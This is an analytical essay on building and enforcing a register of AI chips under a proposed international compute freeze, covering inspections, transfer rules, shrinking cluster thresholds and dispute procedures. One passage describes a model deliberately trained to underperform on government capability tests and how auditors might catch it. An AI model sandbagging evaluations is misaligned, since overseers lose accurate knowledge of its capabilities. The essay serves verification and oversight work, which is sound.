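The simplest way to count a changing stock is to set one cut-off date for every site and work back to it. Suppose inspectors reach a data centre 80 days after the cut-off and count 11,500 chips. If 1,800 have arrived since the cut-off and 300 have left, the site had 10,000 on that date. Inspectors would want the supplier's delivery notes as well as the owner's, since an owner could backdate its own.

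Governments could instead halt deliveries until the count is complete. In the example above, nearly 18 million H100-equivalents would then pile up in warehouses and would still need to be counted. MIRI's draft would stop production at any plant where monitors can't yet track the chips, but it doesn't include a general halt. A less disruptive option would be to let new chips go only to sites that inspectors have already counted. Most deliveries could probably resume within days, because inspectors visit the largest sites first.

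Any date announced in advance gives owners a reason to hurry. With 120 days' notice, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run as large as the low end of Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Owners would also rush to install chips if only installed ones could stay in service. If the rules later let owners replace chips one for one, a larger opening count would permanently raise their allowance, so some might declare chips that don't exist. Inspectors would then have to check for exaggeration as well as concealment.

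A list of chips and models would also miss any training data that companies generated before a pause to use afterwards. AI Futures Project warns that companies might do this ahead of a pause in which they could use their chips only to serve customers. Regulators could count the computing used to generate this data towards any model later trained on it, as the European Commission does for private synthetic data, but only if companies had kept logs of that computing.

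The register should include every chip, whatever its delivery date, but owners should be allowed to replace only chips delivered before negotiators announced the freeze. The same cut-off would suit unfinished training runs. The size of the rush to buy chips before the freeze is hard to predict because no government has yet announced a compute freeze.

### Following a chip from production to destruction

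*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the fullest rules for keeping the inventory current. Monitoring would follow memory and logic chips from the factories that make them through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, until they are installed at a declared site. Relatively few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

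The draft cites the INF Treaty as a precedent because it allowed inspectors to watch former missile plants for 13 years. Monitors outside the plant at Votkinsk only had to look for vehicles big enough to carry a missile, but a worker could take several AI chips out in a bag, so inspectors would have to count chips on the production line. China's growing chip industry is the hardest case, because Chinese factories would have to let inspectors in. MIRI mentions this industry as a caveat but still considers monitoring production quite feasible.

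The treaty's Executive Council could also cap yearly chip output at a level that replaces worn-out chips and allows modest growth. If chips last five years, replacing a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents takes 10 million a year, less than a third of the 33 million that the slower projection implies for 2026. The draft doesn't give a unit for the cap, and it needs one because replacing every H100 with one Blackwell chip would leave the number of chips unchanged but multiply their computing power by about 2.5.

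States would have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, wait for the inspectorate's approval and allow inspectors to watch. If all 33 million H100-equivalents were Blackwell chips in racks of 72, suppliers would ship about 500 racks a day. Inspectors could not attend every transfer at current volumes, so they would have to seal the shipments and accompany a sample. The draft is unclear about small sales. Its text covers every transfer, but the commentary calls only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and rules out registering every loose chip.

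Each state would submit an updated register at least every 90 days. Those updates alone would be too infrequent to enforce a low ceiling on training compute. If 1,000 H100s left a site the day after an update, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, two months before the next register was due. The draft therefore adds continuous monitoring at declared sites, using measures such as resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras.

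In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed that companies issue reports every two weeks. Ten thousand chips provide 3.36 million chip-hours in two weeks, so losing 1,000 of them would leave a gap of 336,000 chip-hours unless the company falsified its log. The reports could reveal a loss sooner than the register would, but they wouldn't identify the missing chips or show where they went.

Broken chips still count as working ones, and owners may not destroy them without supervision or salvage parts from them without permission. Without these rules, falsely reporting a breakdown would be the easiest way to divert a chip. If 3% of 20 million chips failed each year, owners would have 600,000 broken chips to dispose of. A state that falsely reported another 60,000 H100s as broken and kept them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP with them in 12 hours.

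Few chips are retired while most are new, but retirements would matter much more under a freeze on new hardware. Deliveries would stop and the very large number of chips sold in 2025 and 2026 would wear out at about the same time, so most changes to the register would be removals.

### Why the size threshold may have to fall

Better algorithms would make an accurate register less useful, because clusters too small to be on it could train more capable models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the cluster size that gives the same protection after t years is

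threshold = 16 H100-equivalents ÷ rᵗ

The threefold yearly fall that MIRI takes from Ho and colleagues is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from a halving every five months to one every 14 months. The table shows when the threshold would fall to the level of a home computer at several rates within that interval, for both ends of MIRI's range for consumer hardware.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Threshold after one year | After two years | Reaches a home computer with 1/3 of an H100's capacity | Reaches one with 1/10 |
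|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 8.8 | 4.9 | 6.5 years | 8.5 years |
| 9 months | 6.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 5 months | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |

These dates are probably too early, because the calculation ignores memory, and most home computers have far less of it. They also depend on MIRI's low ceiling. With a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold that started at 16,000 chips and fell threefold each year would take almost ten years to reach the better home computer. Even MIRI wouldn't extend the register that far.

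A freeze could make small unregistered clusters a bigger problem. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More people can reach a given level of performance, and everyone can get more performance from the resources they have. The biggest investors can therefore stay ahead even as older capabilities spread. A ceiling on training runs would limit how much the biggest law-abiding developers gain from better methods, while owners of small unregistered clusters could keep catching up.

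Algorithms could improve faster or slower during a freeze. A contribution to *Cruxes for overhang*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that developers now neglect ways to save computing that are hard to find, and would look for them if they couldn't get more computing. But AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow AI-driven progress about sixfold, which suggests that research would slow down. Both could be right, since developers would have more reason to seek efficient methods but fewer chips to test them on.

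MIRI's restrictions on research into more efficient training are meant to keep the threshold from falling. They would also cover research into training across scattered sites, better AI chips and ways to make them. Inspectors would check that any run above 10²² FLOP used only approved techniques. If these measures slowed the threshold's fall from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, it would still be above nine chips after two years and wouldn't reach the level of the better home computer for almost 15 years.

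Research is harder to monitor than hardware. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. It also acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop an entirely different approach to AI, which a register of chips would not reveal.

### Changing thresholds and settling discrepancies

Under the draft, the head of the inspectorate could immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster threshold or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. Officials could stop a known training run within 30 days, but they would need far longer to register small clusters, for which the draft's schedule allows two years. An emergency cut from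 16 chips to five would expire before officials had found most of the newly covered owners.

The inspectorate could check whether the limits still worked by testing models trained within them to see how much capability a given amount of computing now produced. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 in that time. The inspectorate and the council would have to make adjustments between conferences.

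The AI Futures Project suggests a similar arrangement for the United States alone. The government would measure the capabilities of companies' internal models, partly with private tests, and adjust its limits on how companies use their computing. A company could train a model to do badly on the tests on purpose, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research.

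Disputes over the register would usually start with a mismatch. Suppose it lists 20,000 H100s at a site and inspectors count 19,400. The shortfall of 600 might be due to a clerical error, a late delivery, an unreported transfer or a theft. Serial numbers would help inspectors find the last delivery note or destruction certificate for each missing chip.

Another state could then raise a formal concern. The host would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain the difference within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a clarification. These deadlines would be fast enough if 600 H100s were missing, because they would need 49 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but too slow if 100,000 were missing.

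If the other state wasn't satisfied with the explanation, it could take the matter to the Executive Council. The council could order more monitoring, make the host give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend sabotage or military action. But it acts by consensus, so a dispute between its two founding members could stall there. The draft also sets no deadline for correcting an honest mistake before it becomes a violation. Negotiators should set one beforehand, because a register with millions of entries will contain errors from the first day.

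### What could start now

Most of the paperwork needs no new technology. Governments could order owners to update their lists, report transfers and keep broken chips for inspection. Inspectors who visit declared sites could also install security cameras to check that the chips stay there, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests. Companies could start the fortnightly reports voluntarily.

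Researchers with no official powers already maintain a partial list. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its public map covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, at 86 sites, up from 15% ten months earlier. The share rose even though the total was growing fast, but the sites still missing will be harder to find.

Tracking chips remotely would require better hardware. Location checks already work on some chips, but not reliably enough to rule out tampering by a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until something like it is available, the register would depend on people and cameras at each site.

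The international duties would need new institutions, because no existing agency can send American inspectors into Chinese memory factories or Chinese inspectors into American data centres, approve transfers, or revise thresholds for both countries. In the meantime, the two governments could start national registers in a common format that record each chip's type, serial number, site and delivery date. An inspectorate could later merge the registers without asking every owner to register their chips again.
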